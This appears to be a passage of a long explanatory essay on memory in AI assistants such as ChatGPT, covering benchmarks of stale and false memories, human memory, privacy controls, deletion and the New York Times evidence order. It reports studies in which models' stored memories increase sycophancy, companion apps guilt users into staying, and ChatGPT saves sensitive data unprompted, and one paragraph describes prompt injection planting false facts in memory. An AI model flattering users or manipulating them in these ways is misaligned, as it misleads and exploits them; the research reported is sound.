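A different problem arises when the search finds both the old fact and the new one. Chao and colleagues tested LightMem, a memory system, with GPT-4o mini. When they asked directly whether an old fact still held, LightMem retrieved the newer evidence 78 per cent of the time, but it ranked the old evidence first in 88 per cent of cases. For example, a question about cycling to work resembles an old message about cycling more than a newer one about a broken leg, so the search ranks the old message higher. Even when LightMem retrieved the newer evidence, the model answered wrongly 56 per cent of the time.

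The worst error is a memory of something that never happened. Suppose the runner is buying a present for her nephew and asks which sports watches suit a 12-year-old. The system might store that she has a 12-year-old child. It could then suggest family races and, when it later writes a summary, might treat those suggestions as more evidence that she has a child.

*HaluMem* (2025) is a benchmark that tests for such errors separately when a system extracts memories, updates them and answers questions. *MemReader* (2026) reports that one system, Zep, answered 55 per cent of questions correctly, invented answers to 22 per cent and left out information in 23 per cent. Zep also missed 52 per cent of the updates it should have made.

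Strict rules about what to store can reduce false memories. *DyadMem* (2026), another benchmark, generally accepts a lasting memory only if the user stated or confirmed it. It doesn't count the assistant's guesses or treat a single purchase or complaint as enough to establish a preference. Such rules would keep out the imaginary child, but also some correct inferences, such as a preference the runner has shown many times but never stated.

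### People who remember almost every day

Human memory is a poor model of perfection because people change their memories as well as lose them. In an experiment the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1932, English readers retold a Native American story from memory. They left out what they found strange and replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones, such as canoes with boats.

A few people remember far more of their own lives than others do. Researchers call this highly superior autobiographical memory. In 2006, Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh described the first known case, a woman who later identified herself as Jill Price. They asked her without warning for the date of every Easter from 1980 to 2003. She wrote down all 24 in ten minutes, with one mistake, and added what she had done on each day. The researchers could check many of her other memories against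 her diaries.

Her memory was far from complete, though. She was not good at memorising by rote, and when she closed her eyes after hours with her interviewers, she couldn't say what they were wearing. She also described the constant stream of memories as exhausting and a burden.

Later studies found similar limits in other people with the condition. In 2016 Aurora LePort and colleagues reported that these people remembered the previous week about as well as anyone else. They did better on older events, which suggests that they forget more slowly but don't take in much more. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues tested for false memories in 20 people with the condition and 38 with ordinary memories. After studying lists of related words, both groups "remembered" words that had not been on the lists. Misleading accounts also distorted both groups' memories of events they had seen in photographs.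 So even people who can say what they did on almost any day in the past 20 years partly reconstruct what they remember.

An assistant wouldn't have to share these weaknesses. Software can keep an exact copy of a message, and old messages enter a conversation only if something retrieves them. But irrelevant memories do hurt performance when they reach the model. When Yang and colleagues added six memories that were on topic but irrelevant to the conflict, the average score fell from 13.3 to 12.6 out of 20.

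Better recall may also matter less to users than Altman's forecast suggests. *MemUse* (2026) describes a four-month randomised trial in which 40 people used assistants with seven memory set-ups. Accuracy on direct questions about the past ranged from 20 to 70 per cent, but users' satisfaction did not change. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and errors that users didn't notice could not have made them dissatisfied. Still, the trial is evidence against treating recall scores as a measure of how good an assistant is.

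### Should an assistant forget?

In 2017, the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued that memory exists to support good decisions rather than to preserve the past. In their view, forgetting helps by clearing out information that no longer applies and by keeping people from relying too heavily on the details of single events. Memora gives the argument some support in software, since the memory systems used more outdated facts as their stores grew.

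Software can keep everything and rank it, an approach supported by a classic analysis of human forgetting. In 1991 the psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler studied newspaper headlines, speech to children and emails. They found that the longer it had been since a word or a sender last appeared, the less likely it was to appear again soon. Human memory fades in much the same pattern, so forgetting follows the odds that a memory will be needed. But those odds rarely fall to zero, and a lifetime of text takes up so little space that there is hardly any reason to delete the parts least likely to be needed.

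Deleting old facts also measurably hurts performance. The system in *Fortunate Recall* (2026) retires facts once they no longer apply, which lowered its score on LongMemEval's questions about updated knowledge by 6.4 percentage points. The paper attributes the drop to the benchmark, which still expects systems to retrieve the retired facts. That objection is reasonable if the user wants advice for today, but if the runner's new doctor asks when she stopped training, she needs the old plan as well as the new one. As *PACMI* (2026) points out, a memory that should no longer guide decisions can still be valid as a historical record.

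Chao and colleagues built a system called CUPMem on this principle. When new information arrives, it looks for older memories that might be affected, including ones on other subjects, and marks each as current, out of date or uncertain. It keeps the outdated ones as history but doesn't let the model treat them as current. CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's score on STALE from 9 to 68 per cent, though the same researchers designed the test and the system, which may have helped its score. CUPMem was weak on practical requests, passing 32 per cent of the easier cases and 43 per cent of the harder ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 71 and 55 per cent without any memory system.

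Ranking outdated memories lower requires the same judgement as deleting them, because the system must first recognise that they are out of date. But it can correct a mistake only if it has kept the original message. If it wrongly marks the runner's knee injury as healed, for example, it can go back to what she wrote and correct the label.

Keeping everything and marking what has changed is therefore the better design for accuracy. The strongest reasons for real deletion concern harm from the record itself. A friend's secret doesn't worsen the runner's training advice if it sits at the bottom of the ranking, but a thief or a court could still find it.

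## What being remembered does to the answers

An assistant can recall a fact about someone correctly and still use it badly. It also has to determine whether the fact should change the answer, which depends on the request.

When a vegetarian asks for dinner recipes without mentioning their diet, an assistant that remembers the diet should use it in the answer. If the assistant suggests lamb, it has failed, even if it could have stated the user's diet when asked.

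A man whose wife died in the spring asks an AI to recommend a film. He may want a comedy, a film about grief, or an evening when nobody treats him as a widower. The AI's memory of her death is relevant, but it isn't enough to decide what to recommend.

A woman whose chats reveal strong left-wing views asks whether rent control reduces the housing supply. The assistant can use what it knows about her to choose examples or skip the basics, but it should give her the same account of the evidence that it would give a conservative.

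### Remembering without acting

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested recall and use separately on the same facts. They took 1,000 preferences and needs of 50 invented people and worked each one into a chat history in three ways. The user stated it outright, let it slip during another task, such as polishing an email, or revealed it only through their behaviour. In one session the researchers then asked a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" In another they set a task that depended on the answer, such as planning a spring picnic. Their main measure was

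$$\text{utilisation rate} = \frac{\text{facts the model both recalled and acted on}}{\text{facts the model recalled}}$$

GPT-4o recalled 99 per cent of the facts that users had stated outright but acted on only 38 per cent of those it recalled. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled about as many and acted on 72 per cent. Across all three ways of revealing a fact, the best of the 16 systems acted on at most about two-thirds of what it recalled.

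A shorter memory sometimes helped a model act on what it recalled. GPT-4o mini acted on 16 per cent of the facts it recalled when its context window held the whole history, and on 55 per cent when the memory system Mem0 gave it short extracted facts instead.

The researchers then examined 722 cases in which the Mem0 version had recalled a fact but not used it. In 31 per cent of them, supplying the original passage corrected the answer, so the search had caused the error. In 53 per cent, the model also needed the researchers to state the fact that the passage implied. In the remaining 16 per cent, it failed to use the fact even when they stated it.

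Systems were worst at using facts about health. They were second worst at using facts about therapy and emotions, even though they recalled those best. An assistant could therefore recall that the marathon runner has a bad knee and still put hill sprints in her plan.

The test may exaggerate the problem. An answer passed only if it reflected the fact better than the same model's answer without memory, so advice that would have suited the user anyway could count as a failure.

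### Preferences in the wrong place

Models also make the opposite mistake. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 10 invented users a memory of about 152 entries, including five style preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or the nickname "Rambo". Models then wrote messages for these users in 39 formal situations, such as applying to a bank for a loan. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. For example, bold type might suit a message to a tax official because it helps the official find the important figures, but jokes would not.

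The table shows the percentage of preferences that each of four leading models applied.

| Model | Suitable preferences | Unsuitable preferences | Unsuitable preferences, after an instruction to be selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89 | 86 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88 | 61 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88 | 53 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 41 | 22 |

All the models could list every preference when asked. Gemini 3 Pro applied nearly all of them everywhere, and one loan application opened by greeting the bank's officer as a financial wizard. Letting models reason before answering made them apply more preferences of both kinds.

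The instruction to be selective helped a great deal and reduced the use of suitable preferences by less than four percentage points. But Yoon and colleagues deliberately left out borderline cases, so a model that can tell that a bank doesn't want jokes may still struggle with a less clear case like the widower's film.

His request is harder to test because many answers could be right. The assistant may settle on one idea of what he needs and stop offering anything else. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested for this by giving models 100 open-ended requests for advice from 50 invented people. For each request, they pooled the models' suggestions to everyone, marked which would be useful to a particular person, and checked how many of those the person received over 20 attempts. Across 13 models, profiles and retrieved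 memories worsened the measures of narrowing by an average of 42 per cent.

The assistant could avoid much of this by asking the man whether he wants something light or serious, which doesn't require mentioning his wife. But the models that Yang and colleagues tested were better at noticing conflicting memories than at asking the user about them.

### Memory and agreement

For the question about rent control, the main danger is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In May 2025, OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o. It wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Researchers have since found such evidence, although their estimates of the increase differ widely.

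The highest figures come from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models a short list of memories, including a belief or a claim to expertise, and then a neutral question that the memories should not have affected. The median model failed on 98 per cent of the 200 questions. GPT-5.2 did best, failing on 59 per cent, followed by Llama 3.3 70B on 82 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 84 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 88. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 failed on all 200.

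These are not estimates of how often memory distorts everyday answers. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also gave each model three attempts and counted the question as failed if any one of the answers was bad. A model that went wrong in a quarter of its answers, independently each time, would fail on

$$1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58 \text{ per cent}$$

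of the questions, which is about GPT-5.2's score. Still, failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so the questions alone don't explain the result.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used conversations from 38 American students, who took their ordinary questions to a chatbot for two weeks and asked 90 on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice about 10 personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

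| Model | Sycophantic answers without context, per cent | Change with the user's chats, percentage points | Change with a stored profile, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the five models, a short profile summarising the chats did far more harm than the chats did. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for much of the difference. The effect was no larger when a model had a more accurate idea of the student's personality, so knowing the user better doesn't seem to be the cause. Some models also became more agreeable after reading unrelated chats that contained nothing about the user.

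The results for politics were different. The same researchers asked two of the models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of 10 subjects, and the students rated how closely the answers matched their own views. Access to the student's chats made no significant difference overall. But when a model had correctly inferred the student's politics, its answers moved towards them by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This is weaker evidence of a fault than the advice test, because choosing a policy to explain is partly a matter of taste, unlike rent control's effect on housing.

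*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that memory clearly reduced accuracy on factual questions. For example, the stored memory might include that the user learned at school that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, and the user then asks a neutral question about whether it is. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74 per cent of such questions correctly with no memory, 62 per cent with the full earlier dialogue, and between 56 and 63 per cent with seven memory systems.

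The smallest estimate comes from researchers at Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) objected that many tests treat all agreement as a fault, and counted it only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The effect is probably smaller partly because their users already pressed for agreement in the question, through flattery, hostility or appeals to authority, which left less for the profile to add.

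### How a correction gets lost

Suppose the runner tells ChatGPT that running through pain strengthens the knee. ChatGPT corrects her, but she isn't persuaded. If the software then stores only "believes that running through pain strengthens the knee", ChatGPT starts the next conversation with a record of her mistake but not of the correction.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested this process in *Recalling Too Well*. They had one AI model play a user with a mistaken belief and another play an assistant who tried to correct it. The user held firm. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. For moral dilemmas on which most people agree, the table shows the percentage of cases in which a model that had answered correctly with no context switched to the user's wrong answer.

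| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 41 | 35 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 40 | 22 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6 | 55 | 48 | 21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16 | 70 | 61 | 32 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9 | 47 | 31 | 17 |

Mem0's notes averaged only 47 tokens, yet in a more detailed run they cut GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions with two possible answers from 95 to 56 per cent. The effect was much smaller for science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate of switching rose from 1.5 to 4.3 per cent with Mem0. The rate for Qwen 3.5, the worst-affected model, rose from 3.5 to 14.4 per cent.

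Two more comparisons support the explanation that the notes leave out the correction. When the assistant challenged the user instead of agreeing, sycophancy with Zep fell from 25 to 16 per cent, probably because Zep's notes kept some of what the assistant had said. With Mem0, which mainly records what the user says, it barely changed. But when the user finally accepted the correction, sycophancy with Mem0 fell from 42 to 7 per cent.

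The label on the material also affects the answers. On the moral dilemmas, the extracted notes led to sycophantic answers 31 per cent of the time when the software presented them as memories, and 20 per cent when it presented them as an earlier chat. A model seems to treat a "memory" as something to follow.

Notes can also make a claim sound firmer than it was. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that write their own notes for later sessions. In one case, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and named a keep-everything method "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved this as a preference. When the user asked in a new chat for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent told the client to catalogue every item by that method. In 39 per cent of runs, the saved note gave a claim more authority than the user had given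 it.

The agent's later answers relied on a claim 68 per cent of the time when the agent had saved it, and 36 per cent of the time when it had not. Some of that gap may arise because agents save the claims they already find convincing.

Memory can also make answers more accurate. When the user in Bensal and colleagues' conversations was right, memories moved models from wrong answers to right ones in 38 to 43 per cent of the science cases. Memory made the models more likely to repeat what the user believed, whether or not it was true.

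### What reduced sycophancy

The most successful remedy was to record both sides of the conversation. Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracted notes with prose summaries of about the same length that included who had said what. GPT-5.2's sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41 to 13 per cent, and its score on a separate recall test rose slightly, from 74 to 76 per cent. But the summaries had no way to replace old information, so they might work less well over a year than over one conversation. ChatGPT's dreaming process also writes prose, but OpenAI has not said whether the process keeps ChatGPT's objections along with the user's claims.

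Warnings had mixed results. Telling GPT-5.2 that memories might contain opinions or misconceptions reduced the rate to 27 per cent. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, it handled conflicts between memory and evidence better, but its accuracy on requests that called for personalisation fell by 13 to 21 percentage points. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points.

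Supplying fewer memories has a similar drawback. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the models only memories that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, sycophancy failures fell from 88 to 14 per cent, but the models failed on 97 per cent of the questions that required a memory, up from 20 per cent.

Better models may help more than any of these filters. In one of the two agent programs that Mao and colleagues tested, later answers relied on the user's claim in 71 per cent of runs with GPT-5.5 and 15 per cent with its successor, GPT-6 Sol. DeepSeek's newer model showed a similar drop. But saving the claim still more than doubled the newer models' failure rate.

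### Warmth and attachment

An assistant that remembers someone can also become a companion. Altman told Kantrowitz he was surprised by how many people wanted a bond with a chatbot, and said they like it to "get to know them and be warm to them". Kantrowitz reported in *I Spoke With Sam Altman* that Altman planned to let users decide how close to get to the chatbot. Altman said ChatGPT would not press them into an exclusive relationship, though he was convinced some competitors' products would.

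ChatGPT's memory is on unless users turn it off, so leaving the choice to them is not entirely neutral. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to confirm false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. The widower could therefore get worse answers when he most wants kindness.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Among 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people.

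Evidence on what such attachment does to people is mixed, and the main studies did not isolate the effect of memory. In March 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, but did not vary memory. The people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Because participants chose how much to use it, heavy use may have caused their loneliness or resulted from it.

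*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned participants to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or play word games for three weeks. The researchers found no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships, but those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more. Word games differ from Replika in almost every way, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Replika's memory.

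In experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and it did so each day over a week. Feeling heard explained much of the effect. Being remembered might strengthen that feeling, but these experiments didn't compare a companion that remembers with one that forgets.

The MemUse trial varied memory, but its result concerned users' satisfaction, not their attachment, so we still don't know whether memory deepens attachment. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find out by randomly delaying a memory upgrade for some of them.

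Altman's prediction about competitors has more support. In a separate study, De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the app tried to keep the person talking, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. An app with memory could also try to keep them by mentioning their loneliness or a promise they had made the week before.

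## Who controls the record

The marathon runner may want to know what ChatGPT has stored about her, decide what it stores, have it erased, and keep other people from reading it. Having one of these kinds of control doesn't guarantee the others. For example, she might find and delete a memory about her knee while a court order obliges OpenAI to keep the chat it came from.

### Knowing what ChatGPT has stored

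The runner can read her memory summary, ask ChatGPT what it remembers, or open the list of sources that sometimes appears under an answer. OpenAI warns that both the summary and the list may be incomplete.

Researchers have been able to see the older saved memories more clearly because each one the model saved left a trace in the chat log, next to the message that prompted it, and users can export their logs.

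In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these traces to study 2,050 memories. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. About 60 per cent lived in Europe and a third in the United States, and nearly three-quarters were men. The participants asked OpenAI for a copy of their data, as EU law entitles people to do, and donated their chat logs, 65 of which contained memories. All the memories came from the "bio" tool, so they belong to the saved-memory system of 2024, not to dreaming.

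To find out who had started each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 messages, or 4 per cent, contained one. ChatGPT had created the other 96 per cent of entries unprompted. The search may have missed requests in other words, such as "keep in mind that I can't eat nuts", so the true share of unprompted entries is probably a little lower.

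The researchers then had GPT-4o label every entry using the definitions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It found personal data in 28 per cent of entries and specially protected data, such as information about health or religion, in 7 per cent. About a third of the participants had an entry about their health. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries themselves, they agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time but with the model only 74 per cent, so these figures are approximate.

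The 28 per cent figure is probably far too low under the GDPR, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. The entry "Is training for a marathon" names nobody, but OpenAI stores it in the runner's account, so it relates to her. On that reading, nearly every entry is personal data.

The 7 per cent is more worrying, because OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless users asked. Seven per cent of 2,050 is about 144 entries. Even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive information, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive entries without being asked, assuming GPT-4o labelled the entries correctly.

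GPT-4o also found psychological insights in 52 per cent of the entries. Most were less intimate than the term suggests, because Dash and colleagues counted any wish, plan, belief, feeling, perception or piece of knowledge. Of the psychological entries, 73 per cent recorded a wish or preference. The runner's hope of finishing a marathon would count, but the category also included a more intimate entry about a person's loneliness despite having friends and family.

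Most of the memories were faithful to what people had written. GPT-4o rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, and 9 per cent as having weak or no support. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

A larger study, Zaman and Hoque's *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), found much the same in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It examined 7,051 entries from 766 users, again from the older system. The researchers searched for requests in four languages and allowed for misspellings, but found that requests preceded fewer than 5 per cent of the entries. When they tried the feature themselves, ChatGPT did not always notify them that it had updated its memory.

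Zaman and Hoque also describe ChatGPT recording passing complaints as lasting traits, as when it stored a question about a cough as an ongoing condition. Such entries can be harmful, but they were not typical. Their ratings put 82 per cent of entries at no health privacy risk and under 4 per cent in the two highest risk categories. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella also found that most of the contents were mundane. He probably drew on the same donations, since he too had 766 users with memories.

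Dreaming is harder to check this way because a memory drawn from many chats may have no single message to compare it with.

### Deciding what it stores

Dreaming needs no request, so the runner controls what it stores mainly by ruling things out. She can turn memory off, correct an entry, or choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but, according to OpenAI, doesn't delete the source. OpenAI lists no switch for keeping one subject, such as health, out of memory while leaving memory on for everything else.

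Even with memory turned off, ChatGPT's safety features may draw on limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. Parents can also manage memory for a linked teenager's account, and employers can manage it for their staff. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the new memory stays off until an administrator makes it available. Even then, OpenAI tells staff not to enter patients' health information, because the feature falls outside the agreement that covers such data under US health privacy law.

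Dash and colleagues suggest instead asking questions without making them about oneself. They had small open models rewrite users' messages, turning a person's statement that they needed to quit cannabis into a general question about how people quit. In a test on 36 messages, at least 94 per cent of the rewrites revealed less about the user, and about nine in ten still got an equally useful answer. The runner could do this by hand, asking how "a runner with a weak knee" should train, but she would have to repeat the details every time, which memory should save her from doing.

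Outsiders can also influence the record through prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page, email or shared document plants an instruction or a false fact in memory, such as that the runner's doctor has cleared her for hard training. The planted memory can affect answers weeks later, when she has no reason to connect them with a page she once opened. One defence is to set strict rules about what to store and label each memory with its origin, so that software can remove everything from a bad source. Another is to limit what a planted instruction can do. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting for organisations that uses fixed rules to restrict ChatGPT's contact with certain outside systems. This makes it harder for an attacker to extract data, but it wouldn't correct a false fact already in memory.

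### Temporary, project-only and locked chats

The runner can also limit what ChatGPT remembers by choosing a different kind of chat.

| Kind of chat | Uses existing memories | Adds to memory | How long OpenAI keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Yes | Yes | Until she deletes it, then usually up to 30 days |
| Temporary | If she allows it at the start | No | Up to 30 days |
| Project with project-only memory | Only from the same project | Only for the same project | As for a regular chat |
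| Locked | Yes | Only for other locked chats | As for a regular chat |

A temporary chat stays out of her history, and OpenAI does not use it to improve its models. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, she has to choose before her first message whether ChatGPT may use the information it already has about her. If she later saves the chat, it becomes a regular one and can add to ChatGPT's memory of her. If she uses a custom version of ChatGPT that sends data to other companies, they may keep the data for longer than 30 days.

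Project-only memory, which OpenAI introduced in August 2025, keeps subjects separate. If the runner discusses her knee problems in such a project, they won't affect answers about her job, and vice versa. The setting doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps the chats.

Tronco (2026) reports in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that OpenAI began releasing a newer feature, locked chats, on 20 October 2026. A locked chat disappears from the normal history and search, and opening it requires a four-digit PIN or, on some phones, the owner's face or fingerprint. This is useful if the runner shares a laptop or presents her screen at work.

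The lock does little beyond controlling who can see the chat on screen. OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT* says that locking a chat does not encrypt it end to end, change how long OpenAI keeps it, or remove what ChatGPT had already remembered from it. If the runner locks the chat about her knee a week after writing it, ChatGPT may still mention her knee in an ordinary chat while her partner is watching. But if she forgets the PIN and resets it, she permanently loses every locked chat, along with any memories and files stored only there.

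### What survives deletion

When the runner deletes a chat, it disappears from her account at once. OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, and the deadline doesn't apply to a chat that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from her account.

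Information from a deleted chat may also remain elsewhere. The table shows what happens if the runner wants ChatGPT to forget her knee injury.

| What she does | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the chat | The chat and any data from connected apps kept inside it | A saved memory of the injury, and files she saved separately |
| Deletes the saved memory | The note, though OpenAI may log it for up to 30 days | The chat, and mentions in other chats |
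| Turns off "Reference chat history" | What ChatGPT has learned from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Chooses "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | The chats |
| Disconnects her email | ChatGPT's future access to it | Chats that already used her emails |
| Archives the chat | Nothing | Everything |

If a user clears ChatGPT's memory but keeps her chats, the information can return. OpenAI says ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining history when she turns memory back on. To remove a fact completely, she has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned it. She then has to check the memory summary, her other chats (including archived ones), saved files and connected apps.

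For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns this off. Deleting a chat doesn't undo any training already done on it, though a single detail about one person is unlikely to be recoverable from a model trained on trillions of tokens.

### Who else can read it

At work, the runner's employer may be able to read more than she expects. Tronco reports that locked chats still appear in the logs that organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu can get from OpenAI. Eligible Enterprise customers can also get employees' temporary chats for 30 days.

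A thief who takes over a user's account could read years of chats or ask ChatGPT to summarise them. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* describes optional protections against account takeovers, mainly for people at higher risk of attack, such as journalists and elected officials.

Keeping OpenAI from reading the record is much harder. Messaging services such as Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the people in a conversation have the keys to read it. In a conversation with ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers are one of the two ends, and they need readable text to produce an answer. Dreaming also requires them to read old chats while the user is away.

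In August 2025 OpenAI was considering encryption for temporary chats, which don't feed memory. Encrypting all of ChatGPT would be more complicated because features such as long-term memory need continued access to users' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). Apple has partly solved this problem for its own AI features, which can process requests on its servers without making the data broadly available to the company. A similar design for memory might let software read the runner's chats while keeping them from OpenAI's staff, but it would have to protect a lifelong archive instead of a single request.

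### The New York Times case

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had told it to delete. She was handling the evidence in a lawsuit that The New York Times had filed in December 2023, suing OpenAI for training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan note in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order covered data that privacy laws gave people a right to have erased.

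Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The concern was reasonable, since someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might well delete the conversation. But the order also applied to everyone who had deleted a chat for any other reason.

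The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, including temporary chats, as well as many companies that build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt. OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad and broke its privacy commitments to users. Dataconomy reports that Sidney Stein, the district judge, rejected OpenAI's objections and stressed that the company's terms of service allow it to keep data for legal reasons.

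The two sides then negotiated an agreement, which Wang approved on 9 October 2025. OpenAI no longer had to keep chats that users deleted from 26 September onwards, so the order had applied to new deletions for about four and a half months. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, reports that OpenAI still had to retain the logs it had already saved and keep saving data from accounts that the newspaper had flagged. The agreement ended the requirement to keep data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

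OpenAI said that month that it was holding a limited set of user data from April to September 2025. It said that only a small legal and security team could open the data, and that it was not giving the data to the newspaper. A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist.

The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that the newspaper also asked at first for a sample of 120 million chats, and that OpenAI offered 20 million, which it said would take about 12 weeks to anonymise. OpenAI later objected that 99.99 per cent of the chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that did. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that the magistrate judge rejected the objection and ordered OpenAI to hand over the 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

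Removing names protects someone who asked how to boil an egg better than someone whose record contains specific personal details. Zaman and Hoque give the example, with details changed, of a memory recording a user's age (52), commercial family farm and treatment for severe depression at a local clinic. A neighbour could probably identify that person without a name.

By July 2026 the complaint had reversed, and the publishers were asking a judge to sanction OpenAI, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). They accused it of deleting chat logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to find their work in its training data and in ChatGPT's answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In November the judge had yet to rule on whether the case could be decided without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes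 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

A larger memory makes such disputes more serious. The 2025 order concerned conversations with a chatbot. If ChatGPT held everything a person had said, read and done, a similar order could cover all of it.

### Should conversations with AI be privileged?

Altman has called for a law to protect some of these conversations. AINews' *Encryption Could Be Coming to ChatGPT, Says Sam Altman* reports that he pointed out that people bring medical and legal problems to ChatGPT, and that he wanted protection similar to what they have when talking to a doctor or lawyer. This protection, called privilege, lets people keep a communication out of court even when it would be useful evidence.

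The argument for it is that a secret deserves the same protection whether someone tells it to a professional or a chatbot. If the runner tells a therapist that she has been drinking heavily, a US court will usually keep that confidential, but it won't if she tells ChatGPT because she can't afford a therapist. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that lawyer-client privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case.

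One objection to a privilege for AI chats is that it would deprive courts of evidence, and the usual justification for doing so may not apply. When the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in 1996, it reasoned that patients would not speak freely without one. But ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by the autumn of 2026, and many of them confided in it without any privilege. They may do so because they don't know that a court could obtain their chats, though, and they might stop if they found out.

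In return for privilege, doctors and lawyers must hold a licence and act in the client's interest, and they can lose their careers for revealing a secret. OpenAI has no comparable duties. A privilege would keep the runner's chats out of court but wouldn't stop OpenAI from training on them, so it would need to come with limits on the company.

OpenAI would benefit from the change too, since it is often a defendant. If a family claims that a chatbot encouraged a relative's suicide, the conversation is the central evidence. A privilege belonging to the user would let the family release that conversation, but it might keep them from getting other users' chats, which could show that the company knew of a pattern.

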